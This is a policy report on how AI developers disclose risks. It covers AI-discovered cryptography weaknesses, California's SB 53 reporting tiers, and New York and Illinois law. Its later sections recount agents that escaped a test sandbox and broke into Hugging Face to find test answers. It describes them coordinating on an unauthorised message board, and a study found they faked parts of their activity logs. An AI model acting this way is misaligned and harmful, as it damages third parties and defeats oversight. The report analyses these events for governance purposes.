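Researchers had already worked on how AI companies should report discoveries like these. Under the scheme by Kolt and colleagues described earlier, government would see everything developers report, while outside experts and rival developers would see only the findings about risks and safeguards. A biologist could then check a claim about biology, and another company could look for the same ability in its own model.

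Kolt and colleagues expect this information to help developers manage risks better and officials write better-targeted rules. Writing rules is slow, so it suits a gradual rise in what models can do, but it doesn't settle who should organise the replacement of a weak algorithm in millions of machines.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, proposes that anyone who discovers a dual-use capability in a model report it to a central coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. A dual-use capability is one that can help both attackers and defenders, such as skill at finding security flaws. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to analyse the problem and respond, to give them as much time as possible.

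That plan borrows private notice from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but applies it to a model's skill at finding flaws instead of to a particular flaw. The skill can't be repaired the way a flaw in a program can, because it also helps the people trying to fix flaws, and other developers will probably build models that have it too. So defenders have to prepare for it to spread. In the December case, the companies published the evidence that AI models can now find weaknesses in cryptography and kept most of the particular weaknesses confidential, which seems sensible.

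AI companies also share such information among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Like the schemes that run through government, the agreement leaves out the hospitals and small software projects that have to replace the algorithm.

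### Who learned early

The US government learned first, then the British government, and some large companies also heard. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote on X that his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. Briefing Cloudflare is easy to defend because it handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, so its upgrade protects a huge number of sites.

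Most of the people who have to make the change got only the public advice to hurry. They include the volunteers and underfunded laboratories that, according to Soghoian, maintain much of the world's encryption software. A volunteer who doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't tell which part of the code to rewrite first. The California expert group had supported giving advance notice of specific vulnerabilities to those who can fix them, but in cryptography that group is very large, perhaps too large to keep a secret.

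The NSA both defends American networks and breaks other countries' codes, so a weakness that worries its defensive staff could be useful to its codebreakers for as long as foreign governments don't know about it. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew about the flaws before the AI companies found them, and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several US agencies weigh these interests and decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Soghoian thinks "the scales are tilted". None of this shows that the NSA has used the new weaknesses, but it is a good reason not to let the agency alone control the timing of disclosure.

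### Who decides when the secrecy ends

In ordinary disclosure, the finder can publish once the deadline passes. The joint statement sets no date for naming the algorithms and no condition for doing so, such as the replacement of a certain share of systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems content to leave the choice to officials. He said on a podcast that "who sees what when" was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make".

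The US government may want more control over AI cryptography research. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would let it see significant findings first and require security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the agency's pressure on the companies to "a secret regulatory regime".

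Secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the same weakness. Two companies found theirs separately within a few months, which suggests that a third developer with an equally strong model could too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The companies made a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

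These arguments are stronger against a long pause in research than against a short delay in publication. Even three months' warning is useful if the largest networks use it to upgrade. A long pause would also stop the researchers who might find the next weakness before an adversary does.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone with the right skills could test the HAWK attack by running the code, as the cryptographer Matthew Green observed in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). HAWK's designers could also judge for themselves that the problem was real before withdrawing their scheme. Anthropic's published papers of 30 November were on a subject that sounded alarming, but outside experts could also read them and say within days that nobody needed to panic.

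Outsiders have only assurances about the December findings. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break an algorithm completely. The British confirmation adds some support, because a second government's experts called the discovery valid. But Whitehouse's agency heard about it from the NSA, so his confirmation is less independent than one from a stranger who ran the code.

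Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can catch a mistake. In its July post, Anthropic described a second attack, on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Claude took a week to discover it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Outside cryptographers could check the December findings in the same way, but Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. One of Reuters' sources feared that officials might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who could then no longer read it themselves.

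NIST, which sets the civilian standards, could have given the public an independent account, but it posted only one short statement, on 3 December. According to Soghoian, the statement expressed confidence in NIST's new standards, named no affected algorithm and didn't appear to address the private discoveries. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA, which many in the field distrust.

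### How people reacted to half an announcement

Before the partial announcement, rumours had spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. According to Johnson, an "information vacuum" after the announcement filled with claims that banking and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Many people also confused Anthropic's harmless published papers with the secret findings. By Saturday a US official had told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), for *The world is not ending*, that people "don't need to hoard food".

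The government's wording added to the confusion. The three agencies played down the danger in their joint statement, while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, because secrets on classified networks must stay safe for decades, unlike most web traffic. But the NSA could have explained that without naming an algorithm.

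Bitcoin fell sharply that week and cybersecurity shares rose. On the day of the joint statement, bitcoin climbed from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies hadn't told bitcoin owners whether the weak mathematics was the kind that protects their coins. It is unclear from prices alone whether traders feared the secret findings, the published papers or the rumours. Still, anyone briefed privately knew something that could move the market, and the public couldn't check whether they traded on it.

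Soghoian's larger worry is that organisations might rush their upgrades. They spent years planning and testing before they changed their computers for the year 2000, but this time frightened managers might skip both. He cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. It is hard to say whether fuller disclosure would have caused less panic. If the weakness is serious, naming the algorithm could have caused more, though managers would at least have known which systems could wait.

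### What the advocates' positions imply

Soghoian, formerly the ACLU's principal technologist, comes closest to speaking for the harms advocates. He complains, much as they do, that a few companies and an agency with its own interests hold the facts, and that the people who depend on the technology can't contest what they hear. He asks that independent experts know the details and be free to discuss them, not that the attack itself be made public.

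Safety advocates' views of the episode have to be inferred from their earlier proposals. The companies did roughly what Kolt and colleagues recommended by warning the government early and keeping the dangerous details from the public. The research pause fits those proposals less well. Even the emergency halts that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would end within days unless the government went to court, whereas no judge had to approve this pause and no rule says when it ends. The NSA requested the pause but did not order it, and Reuters reported that Anthropic had complied for nearly two months before the public heard about it.

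## California's SB 53, which publishes some reports and keeps others confidential

In the cryptography case, the companies and the US government agreed between themselves who would be told what. California has put a similar division into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish some documents and send other reports only to the state. The division between public and confidential material changed substantially in the last two months of drafting.

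### Who gets what

The law covers frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The duties concern catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

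The table is based on the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. The state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), receives most of the confidential reports.

| Document | Who produces it | Who receives it | When | Public-records requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yearly review; material changes go online within 30 days, with reasons | Already public |
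| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Anyone, on the developer's website | Before or at the release of a new or substantially changed model | Already public |
| Notes on redactions | Any developer that removes text from a published document | Anyone, in the published version | With the document; the developer keeps the original for five years | Already public |
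| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | OES | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Exempt |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Exempt |
| Whistleblower report | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act | No deadline | Exempt |

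SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, only if the theft leads to death or injury. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. This definition did not require anyone to report the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

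Developers may black out parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". No official approves the redactions, and developers don't have to send the state the originals. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. Under SB 53 the attorney general could presumably still demand them in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

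The confidential reports get much broader protection. A developer that publishes a document has to explain its redactions, but California's public-records exemption covers an entire incident report, including any harmless parts, and never expires. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits on access, and they said that releasing the reports might endanger the public or hamper the handling of an incident. That reason is convincing while engineers are still dealing with the problem, but much less so for an incident that the developer fixed two years ago.

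### The yearly anonymised report

From 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports go to the Legislature and the governor, and both must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Legislative staff described them as public summaries, but CalMatters, a non-profit news outlet, pointed out that the public won't learn which models were involved.

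Keeping companies anonymous may be hard. Few companies are large enough to qualify and the definition of an incident is narrow, so the first report could cover one or two incidents, or none. If there is only one, officials can't combine it with others to hide the company, and they might have to remove most of the useful detail instead. If the report listed no incidents, readers couldn't tell whether none had happened that year or developers had failed to report them. The missing audits in New York City are ambiguous in the same way.

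The summaries of internal use have the smallest audience of any document in the act. Neither yearly report covers them, and inside OES only staff with a "specific need to know" may read them. The act lets officials forward incident and whistleblower reports to legislators, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but it gives no such permission for these summaries.

### What changed between July and September 2025

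In July, the bill would have required large developers to publish online any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. They would have set their own schedule and could have redacted sensitive passages, as in the other documents. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, explained that the most serious risks might appear well before release and that publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" to prepare.

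The committee strengthened the bill at that hearing. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. Staff compared letting developers check themselves to letting students grade their own exams. The start date was four years away because there were still few qualified auditors.

The public would have learned little from the audits. Developers would have kept the full reports, and the auditors would have sent the attorney general only a high-level summary. That summary would have been exempt from public records requests and would have reached the public only through the anonymised yearly report. The July bill would also have required developers to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds.

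Most of this was gone by 5 September. The new staff analysis for the 11 September hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists how legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They moved the internal-use assessments from company websites to confidential summaries for OES, dropped the audits, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the threshold reports and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so both the state and the public lost information.

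The final law also requires less detail in the published documents. The July bill would have required a developer to explain why it decided to release a model, what its tests couldn't show, whether it had restricted what outside testers could say, and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The final law requires a developer to summarize the assessments and their results, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

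### Who asked for the changes

Staff credited the changes to the bill's opponents as a group and didn't record who had asked for each one, but letters from July suggest who may have asked for some of them. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing with other trade associations, called the required disclosures "far too specific" and compared publishing security practices to a bank posting a blueprint of its cameras online. The associations also asked legislators to let companies rely on the model cards they already publish, with "only a high-level summary of evaluations" and a note on any third-party assessments. The enacted law comes very close to that. Another industry group, the Chamber of Progress, warned that attackers could exploit the weaknesses that developers disclosed.

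None of the July letters singled out the internal-use assessments, and none could have objected to the audits, because the committee had not yet added them. Judging by the staff analysis, industry pressure probably led to both changes, but no published letter proves it.

Making the summaries confidential didn't satisfy the trade associations either. In September they wrote that reporting every three months was unnecessary and that OES would have to protect the summaries from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. The security worry is fair, because one state office will now hold accounts of how most of the leading developers use their strongest models, which would be very useful to a spy.

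Both sides quoted the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The trade associations cited its advice, described earlier, on handling specific vulnerabilities. But the same passage accepts publishing general details, and the July bill would have let developers do that while redacting the vulnerabilities. The report also warned that transparency is not enough without outside assessments, so dropping the audits moved the bill further from its advice.

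### The supporters

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In a July letter with several technology-equity groups, Secure AI Project praised it as a "low-burden" system that followed the California Report. The letter predates the September cuts to the bill, and that month's staff analysis includes no comment from the sponsors on losing the audits or the public internal-use assessments.

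All three were still sponsors on 11 September, and every supporter listed in July was still listed. Staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the previous week. The sponsors may have preferred a weaker law to a second veto, but that is a guess.

SB 53's supporters came from both groups of advocates. The same list included Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which work on the dangers of advanced systems, and Oakland Privacy, the union SEIU California and TechEquity Action. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for Digital Democracy joined between the two hearings. EPIC and Data & Society were on neither list, which may only mean that they didn't write to this committee.

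Critics quoted by CalMatters mostly objected to what the law leaves out. It doesn't treat discrimination, disinformation or environmental damage as catastrophic risks, and it doesn't cover systems that governments use to score people who apply for benefits. Public disclosure would help people contest these harms more than others. The critics also complained that the public can't request incident reports.

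Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the September list. In its letter, it mentioned the confidential summaries among the provisions it supported and said the law would formalise what it and several rivals already did. It argued that without a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. That argument may be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the law, because a company that already publishes its risk assessments gains when competitors have to do the same.

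### Why internal use is the hardest item

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, and it defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. A company can therefore use a very capable model internally for months without publishing anything about it. The company has to explain in its safety framework how it manages internal use in general, but not what it found when testing a particular model.

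Researchers and customers can make up for some of what a developer doesn't disclose about a released model by testing it and contesting the developer's claims. Nobody outside the company can do this with an internal model, which may also have access that customers' copies lack, such as to the code that trains the next model. Charnock and colleagues warn in their paper on internal deployments that a model with the wrong goals could put flaws into that code or corrupt its successor's training data.

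Secrecy is also more justified than usual, because the details could help competitors or a misbehaving model. The paper sorts what a company could disclose into four types and weighs the benefits and risks of each. The first is capabilities, such as how internal models score on public tests and how they differ from the released versions. Outsiders could use this to spot a sudden jump in ability before release, but competitors might learn about a new training run. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies tell regulators and auditors which family of models an internal system belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay.

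Information on usage includes the tasks a company gives its models and how long the models run without human steering. These details suggest how much damage an accident could do, but publishing them could reveal valuable working methods and attract criticism. The paper proposes that companies publish a general description and give the specifics to trusted outsiders. Some of this information is already public. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that staff using its Mythos Preview model reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

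For safety measures, the paper distinguishes alignment practices, which train a model to behave well, from safeguards, which catch it when it misbehaves. Describing alignment practices rarely helps an attacker, but a detailed account of a monitoring system might, so those details should go to regulators or evaluators through secure channels. The trade associations' comparison with a bank's cameras applies to the monitoring system but not to the training methods.

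Governance covers matters such as which uses a company prohibits, who can use its models and how often it reviews its rules. Most of this information would be useless to an attacker, and publishing it mainly risks embarrassing the company. But to avoid embarrassment, a company that has to publish its findings may decide not to look very hard, or may point to a rival's weaker rules to justify its own.

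Only one of the risks in the paper, disclosing the details of safeguards, is clearly an information hazard. Most of the others concern competition or reputation. If that is right, California's exemption protects a lot of information that would not help anyone cause harm. However, the paper's proposed remedies are reasoned suggestions that nobody has tested as a package, and the paper leaves companies to decide for now what to publish.

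Charnock and colleagues also admit that outsiders would struggle to verify any of these reports, and that a company could understate its risks. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, partly because SB 53 makes them publish a framework that regulators could later use against them. That seems too optimistic, because a framework describes a company's methods, and nobody could use it to show that an unpublished test result was wrong.

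The quarterly summaries have a more basic weakness. The act asks for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, without saying what an assessment must examine, so a company that examines little will have little to summarise. OES has no express power to set the contents. The paper suggests what officials could ask for first:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
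- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones
- what safety measures are in place
- what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews

The paper also proposes a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Companies could make a public version by redacting the summaries they already send to the state. If companies did this voluntarily, it would restore much of what the July bill required.

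### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, divides information much as California's law does. Developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and large ones send the state confidential quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the law creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. That office might therefore be able to specify what a summary must contain, while it is unclear whether California's OES can. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

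The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 required audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits them, along with the whistleblower protections.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

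In Illinois, the developer sends the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency the same redacted copy of the audit report that the public gets. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact what they see on the usual grounds. Only the auditor and the developer are certain to see the full report. Officials see more than the public does in most tiered schemes, but in Illinois the two have nearly the same access to audits. If the state obtains an unredacted copy, the public can't request it. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are also exempt from public requests, as they are in California.

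Supporters of the Illinois bill faced similar doubts about whether there were enough auditors. Representative Didech answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators also changed the audit rules to address concerns from Anthropic and others, partly by adding protections for proprietary information. One law can evidently require public audits and protect company secrets, though it is too early to know how much developers will redact.

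### What an outsider can check

Anyone can check whether a large California developer has posted a framework, whether it covers the ten topics the act lists, and whether a transparency report came out with each new model. Readers can compare companies, notice when one weakens a commitment, and judge the reason it gives. They can also test a released model against its developer's description. The public gets more than New York City's job applicants did, because it is fairly clear which companies have to publish. Outsiders get much less from the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models.

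SB 53 sets no standard for developers' tests, so a developer with a vague framework and shallow tests can comply. Outsiders can't see whether a developer followed its framework or left a bad result out of its summary. The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An outsider who suspects a lie can send a complaint or an incident report to the state but can't enforce the act in court.

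Much therefore depends on two agencies, OES and the attorney general. OES runs the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal, where developers and the public submit reports confidentially. It must review incident reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report. Under the July bill, the attorney general would have both received incident reports and enforced the law. The final act gives these jobs to separate agencies, and it doesn't say how the attorney general will find out that a quarterly summary is late or missing. In Illinois, incident reports go to the equivalents of both offices.

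Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters that the law's effect will depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they have. Whistleblowers could make up for some weaknesses in enforcement, since they can see what the company left out. But the act's new protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in September, so outside testers hired to attack a company's models aren't covered. The new protections also apply only to employees who go to officials or managers, not to reporters, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

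OES could make its work easier to check, without revealing any company's secrets, by publishing the number of incident reports it received and whether each large developer had filed its quarterly summaries. The act doesn't require the report due from January 2027 to include this information, but the act doesn't obviously forbid publishing it either.

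## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach, which no one had to report under SB 53

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. State officials learned about it from what the two companies chose to publish.

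### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had run the test without some of the safeguards used in its public products, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no open route to the internet. The agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, also took part.

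The agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up without permission, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and nobody was hurt. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the right answers but kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score the test.

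### Who knew, and when

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Their own observation |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service | The outage, a day earlier |
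| 16 July | The public | An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face; nobody yet said whose | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Something unusual was happening on OpenAI's own network | An automatic alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI, which then told Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were behind the attack | OpenAI's investigation |
| 21 July | The public, including state officials | The same | OpenAI |
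| 28 July | The public | How the attack unfolded, and that agents had also used accounts on four other services | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's full technical report, including the warnings it missed, and a separate study of the agents' behaviour | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group |

OpenAI told the public within a day or so of making the connection. The delay came earlier, when the people handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no date for that contact.

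### The August hearing

Two Assembly committees discussed the breach on 10 August, at a hearing they had scheduled before the news broke. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of the Office of Emergency Services (OES), told them the state knew about the summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure, not mandatory reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether OES had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow didn't answer yes or no. He said OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

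Snow didn't explain which part of the threshold OpenAI hadn't met. Bauer-Kahan listed the law's requirements on computing power, company size, mass casualties and a billion dollars in damage, and Snow didn't dispute the list. Neither mentioned deception, the one part of the definition that might have covered the breach.

### The four kinds of reportable incident

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, a catastrophe, and loss of control of a model. None of these applied to the breach, because nobody was hurt and the known losses were far below a billion dollars. Apart from the harm requirement, "loss of control" might have been a fair description, but OpenAI's witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, declined to say whether it was until the company had finished investigating.

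The remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, does not require an injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each of these conditions and found them all uncertain.

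On deception, Arnold and Llerena noted in July that the agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task. According to Mission Local's summary, a later study by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much harder to deny.

SB 53's exception for tests probably doesn't cover OpenAI's evaluation. The law excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and this one was designed to measure hacking. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the wording is narrower than that.

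The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to satisfy. It is the one most likely missing here, because a breach of one company's servers is far less serious than 50 deaths, and a small increase in danger may not be enough when almost any improvement in a model's abilities causes one. A developer could still argue that the condition was met. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed and escaped their developer's control, and SB 53 counts both as ways a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

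A developer could therefore have justified reporting the breach, but could just as easily have justified not reporting it. OES could hardly have disputed a decision not to report without facts that only the developer held. Arnold and Llerena object to this design because reports are meant to show how serious an event was, so the law shouldn't require that to be known before anyone has to report.

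### What a confidential report alone would have changed

If the breach had been reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to notify OES. If that period began on 20 July, the report could have arrived as late as 4 August, two weeks after the breach became public on 21 July. It might also have contained little detail, since Arnold and Llerena say that the existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

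Requiring developers to report any agent that reached the internet without permission could have helped more, because OES might have heard in mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OES has no power under SB 53 to stop a test, and it's not obvious what its staff would have done with the news. But someone senior at OpenAI would probably have had to read the report before it went out, and part of the company's failure in July was that its senior people didn't know what a team below them had seen.

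A confidential report would not have reached Anthropic, because SB 53 doesn't let officials forward one to rival developers. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that the company searched about 141,000 of its own test logs "due to the publishing about the incident". It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

### What publication changed

Outsiders asked for more information almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details by 24 July, and OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" without giving a date. Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack four days later. On 29 July OpenAI named METR and Redwood Research as outside reviewers of its models' behaviour. OpenAI had already said that it would share more, so the pressure may have affected only how much it shared and how soon.

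Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the outside review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period leaves out both the May warning and the alert of 19 July. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it handled the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, praised the study of the models but said that it hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures". The public knows about those failures mainly from what OpenAI has admitted.

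Politicians and prosecutors tried to get the rest of the information. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands for information in September. One came from Senator Josh Hawley, who called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026)). By 9 September, the company had told members of Congress little. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued in November, alleging that weak safeguards had led to the breach (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). These actions were possible without an SB 53 report, but only because somebody had said publicly whose agents they were.

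OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter security rules throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, said large firms can absorb such costs more easily than their competitors. It is fair to suspect that OpenAI had this advantage in mind, but the same suspicion applies to most safety rules, and it would have been strange for OpenAI not to ask for any changes after the July breach.

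The request came ten days before the Legislature's session ended, and no amendment to the incident definition appears to have passed by early December. Snow had told the August hearing that OES was still evaluating the thresholds. In late October, legislators were still questioning company executives and calling for wider safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

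### What other companies disclosed

Anthropic published its three cases on 30 July. Guru stressed that Claude had not broken out of anything. An outside firm running the tests had mistakenly left an internet connection open, and Claude got into the systems of three organisations whose names resembled the examples in its instructions. Anthropic stopped the tests, told the organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53's incident rules might have missed that case even if somebody had been hurt.

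Meta later disclosed unauthorised access by its systems as well. In July, KQED had listed Meta among the developers that had revealed nothing, along with Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese companies, and had warned that their silence didn't mean nothing had happened.

In early September, Reuters tied OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed it, although it had published its long account of the Hugging Face breach only days before. Voluntary disclosure that summer was better than most people would have predicted, but readers could not tell how much was missing.

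### Which events to report, and who can read the reports

Much of the argument since July has confused which events a developer must report with who may read the report. KQED noted the difference, writing that telling the state about an incident "is not the same as reporting the incident to the public".

If California only widened its definition of a reportable incident, OES would receive more reports, but the public would still see just an anonymised annual summary. Making the reports public under the present definition would not have disclosed this breach, because no one had to report it. Most proposals deal only with which events must be reported. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. He may well be right, but that doesn't tell us what the public would have learned. OpenAI's August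 request was about monitoring and security, not about which incidents must be reported or who can see the reports.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that are unexpected, that show advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety measures. The Hugging Face breach fits all three descriptions. Under their proposal, a developer could send a short notice during an emergency and the details later. Regulators could write detailed rules and investigate, so they could ask how long a company took to notice a breach or whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

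Readers want companies to have firm assurances that their intellectual property will stay confidential, and officials to be free to pass reports to people who can act on them. They also want government to be able to inform the public, because many useful questions about the breach came from people outside government, including employees of rival developers. An OES spokesperson defended the present scope, telling Mission Local that legislators never meant AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents under SB 53. An office that received reports of every minor intrusion might well miss the serious ones, but that concern is about volume, and this was the first publicly documented case of its kind.

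### The case against prompt publication

Publishing quickly can expose unrepaired flaws. The agents had exploited a previously unknown weakness in another company's software, which OpenAI's systems relied on. OpenAI reported it privately to the maker, and the two were still working on a fix when OpenAI published on 21 July, leaving out the technical detail until later. That risk justified waiting a few weeks to describe the method, but it didn't justify hiding the breach or whose models were responsible. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion.

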